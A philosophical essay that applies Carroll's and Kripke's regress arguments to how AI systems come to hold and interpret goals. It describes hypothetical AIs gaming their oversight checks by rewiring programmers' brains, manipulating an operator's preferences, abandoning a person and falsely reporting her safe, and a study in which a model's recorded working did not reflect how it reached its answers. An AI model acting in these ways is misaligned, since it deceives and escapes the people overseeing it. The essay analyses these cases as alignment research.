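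Blackburn objects that communities are finite too. Everyone's answers together still fit a function that gives 5 for numbers nobody could ever handle, and whatever seems right to the community would be right. The objection is strong against the view that a community's dispositions determine what "plus" means. It is weaker against Kripke's version, which treats the agreement as a brute fact about people and doesn't use it to determine a meaning.

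On this account, the system made a mistake in deleting the drafts if its users would correct it for doing so. Offices already judge their clerks this way. But correction usually comes too late to save a deleted draft, and users may disagree about an unusual case.

Hannah Ginsborg argues that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses to be appropriate. A child who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 may feel that 8 belongs there without being able to state a rule or even knowing that there is one. Ginsborg calls this sense of what is appropriate primitive because it does not come from first grasping a rule, so it does not restart the regress. Critics reply that the uses someone takes to be appropriate still fit more than one rule.

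A system with something like this sense might notice that deleting the drafts did not fit the request, and restore them. That would be valuable, and it resembles the self-correction that Ryle expected of skilled people. But Wittgenstein's pupil also thought that 1004 was the right number to write, and the system could likewise delete 12,000 files and judge that this fit the request.

All these proposals add something to the bare disposition. The judgement of the people who gave and relied on the instruction seems to be enough for the manager's complaint, even though this standard lies outside the system. But she can't use it to predict what the system will do with the next large folder. For that she has to know more about the disposition, and one way to learn more is to test the system on cases unlike those it was trained on.

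### Adding numbers longer than those in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. Like the woman's past sums, a model's training data is finite and fits many rules. They reason that a model that has learned addition should also add longer numbers, or at worst get gradually less accurate. A sudden collapse in accuracy would suggest that it has learned patterns tied to its training data.

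They trained six fairly small models on 50,000 addition problems each, with numbers up to a set length, then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
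| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-2 and OPT barely learned to add, but the other four models did well until the numbers became longer than those in training. When the researchers gave GPT-2 the digits arranged in columns, its accuracy rose to 99.5% within the training range and 58.3% just beyond it, but only to 1.4% on numbers with three or four extra digits. Marking each digit's column, with no information about carrying, raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on these longer numbers from 0% to 34.2%.

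A separate set of tests used ten open models from 2024 and 2025, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the Qwen3 models had their step-by-step "thinking" mode turned off. The abstraction test used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to produce the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to the second problem, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems directly but 86.9% using its formulas, while Qwen3-8B fell from 90.2% to 72.0%.

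With numbers of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score using its formulas fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still found over 85% of the formulas. Trouble with arithmetic probably explains much of the drop, since Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% when it solved the problems directly with the same values for the variables.

The researchers tested recursion, the repeated application of a rule to its own result, by giving five of the models a procedure for addition. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat with what was left, recording every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82% to 0%.

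### What a wrong sum shows

People also get long sums wrong, and nobody concludes that they mean quus by "plus". If a clerk gets each column right 98% of the time, she will get about 90% of 5-digit sums right but only 49% of 35-digit sums, while following the same rule throughout. Qwen3-32B's accuracy in the recursion test declines only somewhat more steeply than hers. Llama-3.1-70B's declines much more steeply than a constant error rate would explain, since that would have left it with about 25% at 35 digits.

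The results in the table are harder to explain as slips. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 94.4% to 0.1% when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training. A clerk whose school exercises stopped at 15 digits would presumably not start failing at 16. The drop comes right at the edge of the training data, which is good evidence that the model's disposition depends on the length of the numbers in a way that addition does not.

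Even so, the model may have had trouble reading longer numbers rather than adding them. The gain from marking the columns suggests that Qwen3-0.6B was partly losing track of which digits belonged together, as people also do. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not fully separate the two abilities. Looking at the wrong answers would help, but their all-or-nothing scoring counts them all the same. Someone who means quus says "5" every time, whereas someone who has lost her place usually gets most of the digits right.

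Barman and colleagues also take Kripke's argument as a reason not to expect models to learn rules from finite data. This goes too far, because people learn from finite data too, and by the same argument they would never learn to add. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes an answer correct and doesn't predict what anyone will say, so no test result could refute the sceptic. A model that added 50-digit numbers perfectly might still give 5 for longer ones.

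On 5-digit sums, Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct answers out of 100, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, it almost always removed the right digits, but its carries were right only about half the time, no better than if it had always written the same value. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a string of zeros for the result, continued past the point where it should have stopped, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

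Kripke's test for saying that someone means plus includes agreement in procedure, and here the recorded procedure had little to do with the answers. Qwen3-32B resembles a pupil who can add but doesn't follow his teacher's method. He works out the sum in his own way and then fills in the working the teacher asked for. The prompt still made a difference. At 35 digits, the model got 39% of sums right with the procedure and 26% when asked only for the answer. If the system on the shared drive kept this kind of record of its reasons for each file, the manager could not use the record to find out why the system had deleted the drafts.

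## The puzzle applied to wanting and acting (1995–2005)

In the 1990s several philosophers asked whether Carroll's puzzle also applies to the step from what a person wants and believes to what she does. Someone with a goal has to act on it, whereas Harry only had to form a belief about a raven and Wittgenstein's pupil only had to write down the next number. A person can want a drink, know how to get one, agree that she ought to get it, and still stay in her chair.

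### Agreeing without acting

In 1995, *Mind* marked the centenary of Carroll's dialogue with a group of papers that included Simon Blackburn's "Practical Tortoise Raising". Blackburn's Tortoise accepts every reason Achilles offers for doing something, whether moral or about how to get what it wants, and still doesn't do it. Achilles can add that it would be irrational to ignore such good reasons, and the Tortoise can accept that too without acting. Blackburn concludes, much as David Hume did, that no list of accepted statements is enough to move the will without a desire or some other passion. Having a desire is different from accepting the statement that one has it, which would only add another statement to the list.

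In the same volume, G. F. Schueler retold the puzzle as a story set on a street corner. The narrator is walking to the library when old Mrs. Ganderhoot, who has been standing in the rain, lists facts about her situation. The narrator accepts them all but steps off the kerb without her. She then argues that these facts support helping her, that morality requires it, and that nothing else counts against it, so the narrator ought to help. She writes down each point she wins on a pad. The narrator agrees with all of them and still runs across the road alone.

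Schueler argues that "you ought to help" adds nothing to the reasons for helping. If a woman has waited a long time in the rain, her wait is a reason to help her, and when she says "ought" she only points out that there are such reasons. If the "ought" were a further reason, a complete list of reasons would have to include it, the longer list would support a further "ought", and so on without end. Schueler adds that people can fail in the same way with beliefs. Someone may see that the evidence against a friend is overwhelming and still not believe that the friend is guilty.

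This comparison with belief limits what Blackburn can conclude. Few people would say that the Tortoise needs a passion before it can infer Z from A and B. If a reasoner can get from premises to conclusion without a passion, a person might also get from "I ought to" to doing it without one. Blackburn seems right that accepting one more statement won't move the Tortoise, but he needs a further argument to show that only a desire could.

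### Ann and the vending machine

If the Tortoise lacks a desire, the obvious remedy is to give it one. James Dreier examined this remedy in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997), and according to Jollimore's *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (2005), he named his argument after Carroll's Tortoise. The argument concerns what Dreier calls the means/ends rule: if you want to do one thing, and believe you will do it by doing another, you ought to do the other.

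Thomas Nagel had already found a puzzle in this seemingly obvious rule in 1970. Finlay (2023) recounts in *Motivation to the Means* that Nagel wondered how thirst could lead anyone to put a coin in a slot. Thirst by itself has nothing to do with coins. A belief about vending machines supplies the connection, but it doesn't explain how the belief and the thirst combine to produce the action. Finlay quotes Christine Korsgaard's remark that one can easily imagine a being who works out the means to her ends and is not moved by the result.

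Suppose that Ann is such a being. With the vending machine as the example, Dreier's argument runs like this:

1. Ann wants to drink a soda, and believes that she will get one by putting a coin in the machine.
2. She accepts the means/ends rule and agrees that she ought to put the coin in, but this does not move her at all.
3. Perhaps she lacks a desire to comply with the rule, so suppose that she acquires one.
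4. She believes that she will comply with the rule by putting the coin in.
5. She now wants to comply and believes that putting the coin in is how to do it. But at line 1 she also wanted something and believed that putting the coin in was how to get it.
6. If she does not take means to her ends, the new desire will move her no more than the old one did. If she does, she did not need the new desire.

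One could give her another desire, to take the means to complying with the rule, but she would have the same trouble acting on it. Line 6 resembles Padró's dilemma, in which people either already use a rule of inference or cannot adopt it.

The second half of line 6 rests on an unsupported assumption, that anyone who takes the means to one end takes the means to all of them. Ann might resemble Fiore's Barry, who could instantiate universal statements about statements but not about ravens. If complying with the rule is the only end that moves her to take means, her new desire will get her to buy the soda and to pursue everything else she wants. Finlay mentions a similar possibility, that people have a standing desire to take the means to whatever else they desire, and remarks that natural selection would favour creatures with such a desire. Dreier's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does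 show that at least one desire must lead to action without help from a desire to take means.

One might also object to line 5 that putting the coin in is complying with the rule, not a means to complying. Donald Davidson's example, which Finlay discusses, is a man who wants to turn on the light and flips the switch. Flipping the switch is turning on the light, so his motivation doesn't have to pass from one thing to another. Finlay replies that most desires are not like this. Someone who wants to own the watch in a shop window has to go into the shop first, and going in isn't owning the watch. The desire to comply may therefore be easier to act on than the desire for a soda. But Ann still has to get from "I want to comply" and "doing this would be complying" to doing it, and giving her another desire won't remove that step.

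Finlay's own solution is to deny that Ann could exist. On this view, part of wanting something is having some motivation to do what one believes will bring it about. Ann may leave the coin in her purse because she is saving up for the bus, but if her belief about the machine gives her no motivation at all to use it, she does not want a soda. This resembles Brown's view that to understand "if" is to be able to draw conclusions with it. If Finlay is right, a desire already includes some motivation to take the means, so nobody needs to add it. But anyone hoping to give Ann a goal would then have to give her that motivation too, and could not do it just by persuading her that the soda is her goal.

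### Treating something as a goal

Peter Railton's paper on reasoning about belief and action appeared in the same collection as Dreier's. In *Constructivism and particularism*, LeBar quotes Railton's diagnosis of Carroll's puzzle: "Rules of inference differ essentially in role from premises, not in modality". Modality here means whether something merely is true or must be true. If Achilles wrote "*necessarily*, if A and B are true, Z is true", his premise would be stronger, but it would still be a premise.

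Railton applies this point to goals and evidence. Suppose Ann tries to make the soda her goal by adopting the further goal of treating it as one. She then has two goals, and she still has to treat the new one as a goal. Similarly, treating a wet pavement as evidence of rain means becoming more confident that it has rained. Someone could believe that the pavement is wet and that wet pavements are evidence of rain without becoming more confident. This part of the argument seems secure, because it doesn't depend on whether desires, judgements or something else moves people to act.

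It leaves open what treating something as a goal does consist in. A bare disposition to act is not enough. Warren Quinn imagines a man who tends to turn on any radio that he sees is off. Quinn cannot see how this tendency gives the man any reason to turn on radios. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees, and compares it to a tendency to fall asleep in department meetings, which does not show that someone values sleeping there. If the man wanted the radios on, we would expect him to look for batteries when a switch didn't work, and to leave the switch alone once he learned that it was connected to nothing. The disposition that ends Dreier's regress therefore has to respond to beliefs about what will work.

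### A special status for means and ends

Jollimore notes that people tend to treat an action's usefulness for someone's ends as an "automatic" reason to do it. But when an action is morally required, many philosophers ask for something more before they agree that the person has a reason to do it. Dreier's argument offers a justification for this difference. If someone accepts a moral principle but is not moved by it, a desire to be moral would lead her to follow it, provided that she takes means to her ends. Adding desires won't help someone who is not moved by the means/ends rule itself. Dreier concludes that this rule has a special status because it does not depend on a desire to follow it.

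Dreier is right about the difference where desires are concerned. But suppose Ann's desires never move her directly, and she always does what she thinks she ought to do. She accepts the means/ends rule, concludes that she ought to put the coin in, and puts it in. She has learned the rule as a stated principle, and she needs no desire to comply with it. Dreier could reply that she must at least want to do what she ought. That reply assumes that only desires can move people, which the parallel with belief has already given reason to doubt. The regress shows that some step from accepting to acting must be built in, but not that it must be the step from ends to means.

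Brunero (2005) rejects both Dreier's and Railton's accounts of how Carroll's puzzle bears on means and ends. In Brunero's view, instrumental rationality (rationality in taking means to ends) involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. That commitment cannot also be one of the things it combines. For Ann, an attempt to include it would go like this:

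| What Ann wills | The commitment to combine this with taking the means |
|---|---|
| E: to drink a soda | C₁: if I will E, to take the means to E |
| E and C₁ | C₂: if I will E and C₁, to take the means to E |
| E, C₁ and C₂ | C₃: if I will E, C₁ and C₂, to take the means to E |

Each time Ann moves the commitment into the left-hand column, she needs another commitment to connect that column with what she does. Brunero concludes that this regress doesn't support instrumentalism, the view that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality. This view matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains, it would mean that someone could refuse to act morally without being irrational if morality didn't serve their ends.

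Brunero's conclusion seems correct, since the same regress arises for requirements that have nothing to do with means and ends. One example is the requirement to keep one's promises, which combines having promised to do something with doing it. A man who breaks his promises does not become reliable by promising to keep them. This regress doesn't prove that promise-keeping is a requirement of reason. What Brunero calls a "commitment" has to include a tendency to take the means. If it were only something that Ann accepts, she could accept it and still do nothing.

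### Whether the rule can stand alone

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, argues that the requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot be the only requirement on action. She criticises two accounts of this requirement, one of which is the rationalist view that people simply know, as a fact, that they have reason to take the means to their ends. As Tanyi (2017) reconstructs her objection in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, a person can ask why they should care about this fact. The rationalist might answer that everyone has the further end of taking the means to their ends. But the reason to take the means to that end is the same fact again, so the answer gives the person no more cause to care about it.

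This is close to Dreier's argument, although LeBar notes that Korsgaard never explicitly discusses Carroll's example. Korsgaard compares acting well to being able to use a map, an ability that "cannot be given by another map". Little flags marking the good routes would not help a traveller who couldn't use the map.

Korsgaard also objects to the empiricist account, which she finds in Hume. As she reads him, what a person most wants is whatever he actually pursues. If so, nobody could fail to pursue what he most wants, and a rule that nobody can break doesn't guide anybody. Hubin compares such a rule to the command of the king in *The Little Prince*, who consults an almanac and then orders the sun to set at about twenty to eight. But Hubin shows that the objection applies only if we identify a person's ends by her behaviour. He gives the example of Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship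 with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by avoiding arguments. The relationship will improve only if she stands up for herself, though. Her behaviour doesn't serve her end, so the rule can guide her to act differently.

Finlay's account faces a version of the same objection, since a person who necessarily has some motivation towards the means cannot fail to have it. *Against All Reason?* goes further and questions whether there is any norm about means. It should be reasonable to expect people to meet such a norm, and they should also be able to violate it, but the paper finds no interpretation that meets both conditions. Finlay could still explain why Ann acts, but not by saying that she is obeying a requirement of reason.

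Korsgaard's own account also contains a regress. She holds that people act for a reason only if they recognise it as a reason and this recognition moves them. In 2004 Railton asked how that could work if every such response needed another act of recognition to guide it. He answered that much rational activity is automatic, and that people rely by default on their senses, memory and thoughts without first judging them trustworthy. Tanyi, drawing on T. M. Scanlon, objects that standing judgements about what counts as a good reason lie behind this automatic activity, and that people can demand a justification for those judgements. They can, but the demand doesn't restart the regress about action, because if a standing judgement affects what people do without their having to apply it, it already works automatically, as Railton describes.

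Finally, Korsgaard argues that no one can be required to take the means to their ends unless some ends are also required. If Amelia ought to do what serves her real wants rather than whatever she is tempted to do, those wants must have some authority over her. When she has a reason to pursue an end, the means/ends rule can give her a reason to take the means, but Korsgaard thinks it cannot supply the reason for the end.

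Hubin answers with H. L. A. Hart's account of law. Courts decide whether a statute is valid by applying a basic rule that the society accepts, which Hart calls the rule of recognition. That rule is neither valid nor invalid, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long. For Hubin, a person's ultimate ends are likewise neither rational nor irrational in themselves. They are facts about her, and calling an action rationally advisable means that it serves them.

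The regress doesn't settle this disagreement. It supports Korsgaard's point about the map, because a person must be able to use a map whatever her ends are. But it doesn't show that any ends are required, and Korsgaard's argument that some are depends on what gives an end its authority. Hubin accepts that without required ends, calling an action rational is weaker praise than many philosophers would like. On his account, committed Nazis may have reasons to do terrible things, and he would urge them to act against those reasons.

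## The argument applied to AI goals and how far the parallel holds (2008–2020)

A second desire did not help Dreier's Ann, because she had no tendency to do what would achieve the things she desired. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a mind containing only beliefs would have similar trouble. His essay *Created Already In Motion* retells Carroll's dialogue, then moves from drawing conclusions to acting on them. Over the following decade, AI researchers and their critics debated whether a machine clever enough to understand its designers could still fail to do what they meant.

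### Fuzzle

Yudkowsky uses an invented word, "fuzzle", where people might say "right". He imagines a mind that can use modus ponens and believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, it is fuzzle to pull the child off, and that a toddler is there now. The mind concludes that pulling the child off is fuzzle, but does nothing. To act, it needs a process that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. McCarthy's advice taker had such a process, which carried out every conclusion that began with "do".

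Adding beliefs does not give the mind this process. If the mind came to believe that it is fuzzle to send fuzzle actions to the system that controls movement, it would have one more belief about what is fuzzle, but still no process that acts on such beliefs. A proof that minds with the process are more fuzzle than minds without it would make a difference only if the mind already tended to replace its own program with any program it believed to be more fuzzle. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind has to be "created already in motion", and that no argument can make a rock move.

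One reader tried to restart the regress in the comments by arguing that the mind also needs a second process that tells it to run the first, and a third that tells it to run the second. Another answered that "dynamics don't say things; they do things". This is des Rivières's point about hardware, which runs without anyone telling it to.

A different comment suggests that a word like "fuzzle" could come to affect what people do by drawing on tendencies they already have. Children do things long before they have a word for the right thing to do. They learn the word as a name for things they already tend to do, and when somebody later tells them that something else is fuzzle too, they do that as well.

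The process works equally well with terrible beliefs. If the mind believed that leaving toddlers on the tracks was fuzzle, it would leave them there. The last commenter on the essay objects more generally that having to start somewhere "doesn't mean you are starting in the right place". That is correct, and Yudkowsky doesn't answer it in the essay. He showed that a mind needs some built-in processes, but not how its designers could get the right ones.

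### Would a clever machine misread its designers?

People leave most of what they want unsaid. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) points out that nobody could list every exception to a request, but that a competent person can usually guess the unstated ones from context or knows to ask. The misunderstandings that remain are normally not much worse than a friend bringing hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced.

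Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a highly intelligent machine would cope too, and he criticises stories in which it does not. In one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people's brains, so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a world they would enjoy. Loosemore remarks that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet in the story the proposal comes from a machine so intelligent that nobody can stop it.

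He suggested that designers include checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had already called this "an extremely good idea" in 2011, but he warned that programmers could also make mistakes in code for "do what I mean". For example, an AI that aimed to have the programmers satisfied with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that has to check with its programmers before it acts would have to check before rewiring their brains.

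Who is right depends on how the check works. If the program scores outcomes by how satisfied the programmers end up, rewiring them gets a high score. If it blocks every action the programmers haven't approved, it can't rewire them without their approval, and Loosemore's answer succeeds. Even then, the program needs a way to tell which actions require approval. It can't ask about everything, because asking is also something it does to the programmers, and its wording may affect their answer.

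Loosemore traces the stories to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that once an AI's reasoning has reached a conclusion, the AI will never question it. A superintelligent AI would know that its information could be out of date, that its probabilities contained errors, and that it had cut some searches short. Its programmers could tell it that the plan with the jars was just the kind of mistake to expect from such reasoning. He thinks no coherent system could know all this and still go ahead. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context, as human minds do. (He counts seven billion working minds of that kind, and no general intelligence of the strictly logical kind.)

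Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises without drawing the conclusion, and an AI could similarly accept that its reasoning may have gone wrong without being disposed to reconsider anything. An AI that did reconsider would also need a standard for what counts as a mistake. Suppose its actual goal is to produce as many smiles as possible, and the programmers protest that this isn't what they wanted. The AI has learned something about the programmers, but nothing that casts doubt on its plan for producing smiles. Like the mind that somebody tried to reform with a proof about fuzzle, it would redesign itself because of their protest only if it were already disposed to change its program on such grounds.

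### Understanding that comes too late

Rob Bensinger had replied to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent AI would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that its makers would write only a much simpler first program, which would then improve itself, guided by the goals they had given it.

If the makers tell this first program to start reading their sentences as they mean them, it may not yet be able to read that sentence as they mean it. They could instead order it to wait until it is clever enough to understand what friendly goals are, and then to adopt them. But somebody has to turn that order into code, using whatever the programmers think are good signs of friendliness. If one sign is slightly wrong, the system will follow it and change itself into something they didn't want, much as Thompson's compiler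 would have passed on a wrong number for the vertical tab. The system will eventually understand the mistake, but by then it will have other goals, which may give it no reason to correct anything. Code that reliably made a system care about its programmers' intentions would prevent this, but Bensinger did not think it could serve as a short cut, because writing such code is the whole problem.

Loosemore protested that this was not his argument. He was discussing an AI that sincerely sets out to make people happy and comes to believe that putting them on a drip would do so. In the design he had in mind, checking with people was part of the goal, so the AI would want to check as much as it wanted anything else. Others replied that an AI with that goal might well behave as he described, but that he had assumed the difficult part, which was giving it the goal.

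Loosemore and Bensinger were largely answering different questions. Loosemore describes a system that already has suitable interpretive and executive dispositions, and he is probably right that it would not put people in jars. Bensinger asks where the system got those dispositions. Carroll's regress supports Bensinger to the extent that the system can't have got all of them from sentences, but it gives no reason to think that building them in is especially hard.

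The institute's side did not generally claim that a superintelligent AI would misunderstand people. *varieties of doom* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". Readers of that post disagree about whether Bostrom expected AI to reach such understanding before it became superintelligent or only when it did. The timing matters because Bensinger's argument works only if the AI has its goals before it has that understanding.

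### Goals that nobody writes by hand

Critics later objected that all this assumed programmers would write an AI's goals by hand. In a discussion headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one participant complains that "an architecture dependent issue is being treated as a universal truth". The other answers that the supposed truth is only that programs execute their code. That is true of every program, but it proves less than the reply suggests, because the code of a learning system may not state its goals. It may contain only a procedure for adjusting millions of numbers, and the system's goals, if it has any, depend on how those numbers turn out.

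*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a 2023 post, explains why earlier writers thought an AI needed its goals before it learned anything. They thought it might improve very fast and unpredictably once it began to learn. Letting it learn before giving it safe goals would then be reckless, so developers couldn't use its understanding to choose those goals. The post argues that neural networks, at least below human level, have turned out to learn at a fairly predictable pace. Developers can therefore pause training when a system understands a good deal about people but isn't yet dangerous, and set its goals then.

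Steven Byrnes has proposed one way to do this. Roughly, the developers get the partly trained system to think about a concept such as human flourishing and record which of its internal units are active. They then strengthen the connections from those units to the part of the system that evaluates plans. Nobody has to define human flourishing, because the system has already learned the concept. This resembles the comment about children and "fuzzle", except that here the developers make the connection.

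The post agrees with Bensinger that understanding what people want does not make a system want it. It disagrees only about the order of events, and its argument there is the better one if learning is gradual. The developers still depend on the system's concept being close enough to theirs, and the post leaves open whether the system would keep the goal as it continued to learn. But if the approach works, the system understands people early enough for that understanding to be useful.

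### The two regresses side by side

Both sides in this dispute could accept that a system needs some dispositions that it does not get from sentences. To see how much of that conclusion really comes from Carroll, it helps to set out the two regresses as arguments:

| Step | Carroll's regress | The intent regress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before drawing a conclusion from some premises, a person must accept a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. | Before settling how to take an instruction, a system must have a further instruction saying how its author meant it. |
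| 2 | Adding the further premise produces a new set of premises. | The further instruction is a new instruction. |
| 3 | So there is always another premise to accept first. | So there is always another instruction to settle first. |
| 4 | Nobody can get through an endless series of premises. | No system can get through an endless series of instructions. |
| 5 | So if 1 is true, nobody ever draws a conclusion. | So if 1 is true, no system ever settles how to take an instruction. |
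| 6 | But people do draw conclusions. | But systems do settle how to take instructions. |
| 7 | So 1 is false. People draw some conclusions without first accepting the further premise. | So 1 is false. Systems take some instructions in one way or another without a further instruction. |

Both arguments are valid, and their form is the same. Each shows that the demand in line 1 cannot apply in every case.

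Line 1 is more tempting in the intent regress. Thomson pointed out that Achilles had no reason to accept the Tortoise's demand. But the manager may have a very good reason to explain her order, because the system may lack the information to identify which reading she has in mind. Her mistake would be to conclude that every instruction needs explaining because this one does.

The lines numbered 6 differ less obviously. People who draw Z from A and B get it right, but a system that settles how to take an instruction may get it wrong, as Teitelman's DWIM did with other people's typing errors. If the line were strengthened to "systems do take instructions as their authors meant them", the argument would show that some correct readings need no further instruction. But the stronger line is true only of systems that already read instructions correctly, so nobody can use it to show that a new system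 will.

### What the shared conclusion leaves open

Line 7 rules out only one source of the disposition, a further instruction that the system has to read. It does not follow that the reading a system reaches without help is the one its author intended, or that programmers have to write the disposition by hand.

Every series of clauses has to end in some way of reading that the system already has, but different series can end in different ones. A third mistake is to infer that one master disposition must lie behind all the others, which is like inferring that one woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. The system on the shared drive might rely on one disposition to read "old", another to read "clear out", and a third to recognise that the manager is joking, without having a general ability to understand meaning from which all three come. A system that reads requests about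 files very well may therefore read requests about people badly.

Stating what one wants is still useful. Suppose the system has no idea which files the manager considers old, but applies the phrase "replaced by a later version" just as she does. If she tells it that this is what she means by "old", she gives it nearly all it needs to find the right files. Her sentence depends on a disposition the system already had, but that disposition alone would not have led it to those files.

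### Idle premises and informative clauses

The manager's order has at least four readings, because "old" and "clear out" can each mean two things. Explaining "old" leaves two readings, and adding that the system should archive rather than delete leaves one. By contrast, the premises Achilles adds in Carroll's dialogue (C, D, E and so on) rule out no possibilities, however many he writes down, because each is true whether or not A and B are.

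For the same reason, his premises can do no harm, whereas a clause about intent can. If the manager is in a hurry, she might explain that "old" means anything from before last year. That includes the contract signed seven years ago, so a system that would have spared it without her explanation may now delete it.

Clauses meant as safeguards can fail in the same way. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which makes the future its user asks for more likely. It has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, and it treats any future in which someone presses the button as extremely undesirable. A burning beam falls on the user just as he reaches for the button. The safeguard ruled out only outcomes in which users pressed the button, though the designers presumably wanted to rule out any outcome users would regret.

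The two regresses also differ in practice. The Tortoise never accepts Z, and Achilles spends months writing in his notebook. An AI that lacks the right clause usually acts anyway, on whatever reading it has, so the risk is that it will complete the task on a wrong reading. Some systems do stop when they are unsure, as SHRDLU did when it asked what "on top of" meant, but only because somebody gave them a tendency to ask. A system without that tendency, or one that is confident of a wrong reading, will carry on.

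Loosemore's argument concerns misreading, and on that point it has held up well, since language models understand most ordinary requests. But a system can understand a request and still not act on it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a human example. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they do not adopt that aim or conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

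The comparison is limited because natural selection has no intentions, as Soares acknowledges with his quotation marks, and it never shaped people to find out what it was selecting for and pursue it. Developers can train a system to find out what they want and do it. So the example shows only that understanding its developers would not be enough to make such a system obey them, not that it would ignore them.

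### Estimating what someone wants

A system might do better if it treated what people say as evidence of what they want. Soares sketches such a design, which he calls a "do what I mean" architecture. The system builds a model of the world and identifies the part that represents its operator. It then uses explicit rules to extract the operator's preferences from that part, and ranks possible outcomes by those preferences. Soares warns that if the ranking depends on the operator, the system could improve its results by changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. It can't avoid influencing her, since every question it asks will influence her a little.

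In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah proposed a way to distinguish doing what people mean from doing what they say. A system that does what people say pursues a written goal, while one that does what they mean treats the goal as a latent variable, a quantity it cannot observe and has to estimate. An existing method, inverse reward design, already worked this way. It treats the goal the designers wrote as evidence about the goal they intended, and keeps several possibilities open.

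Shah suggested that a system built to do what people mean should also have a layer that simply does what they say. If the true goal is not among the possibilities the system considers, perhaps because it depends on something the designers never thought to include, the system may become certain of a wrong goal. With the added layer, it would still shut down when people asked it to, even if it was sure they were making a mistake.

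He later came to like the definition less. The idea of what a system is "optimizing" seemed too vague to build on. He also thought the definition was far too broad, because in any problem where a system observes only part of its situation, the goal can depend on something hidden. What the system pursues depends on how the hidden variable is connected to what it observes.

A small calculation shows how much this connection matters. Suppose that before the manager types anything, the system assigns a 90% probability that she wants it to archive the superseded drafts and a 10% probability that she wants it to delete every file that hasn't been opened for a year. Then she types "clear out the old files".

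| What the system assumes about people | Chance she would type this if she wanted drafts archived | Chance she would type this if she wanted unopened files deleted | Resulting probability that she wants drafts archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| They write exactly what they want | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| They write loosely | 40% | 50% | 88% |

In the first row, the result is 0.9 × 0.01 divided by (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.15. In both rows, the system starts with the same beliefs, reads the same sentence, and treats what she wants as a latent variable. But it expects her to be pleased in one row and appalled in the other if it deletes the files. The difference comes from its assumption about how people write, which is an interpretive disposition. If she adds "read that as I mean it", the system will use the same assumption to interpret her addition.

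Soares gives a case in which a bad connection would be harder to notice. A woman asks the system to get her friend into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saves to make the woman's life more pleasant, and tell her that the friend is safe. If it infers her preferences from how she responds to what she sees, it may conclude that she prefers the second option, even though she would be horrified if she knew what had happened.

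### Three explanations of one slice of cake

The system could collect far more evidence by observing everything the manager does as well as what she types. In this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. The function assigns a number to each thing the person could do in each situation, according to how much they want to do it. Most versions assume that people act rationally, apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption.

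They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. To make this task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose someone offers Clara a slice of cake and she takes it. Here are three explanations:

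| Clara | Value to her of taking it | Value to her of leaving it | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is rational and likes cake | 1 | 0 | the option with the highest value | takes it |
| is anti-rational and hates cake | −1 | 0 | the option with the lowest value | takes it |
| wants nothing | 0 | 0 | takes cake, whatever the values are | takes it |

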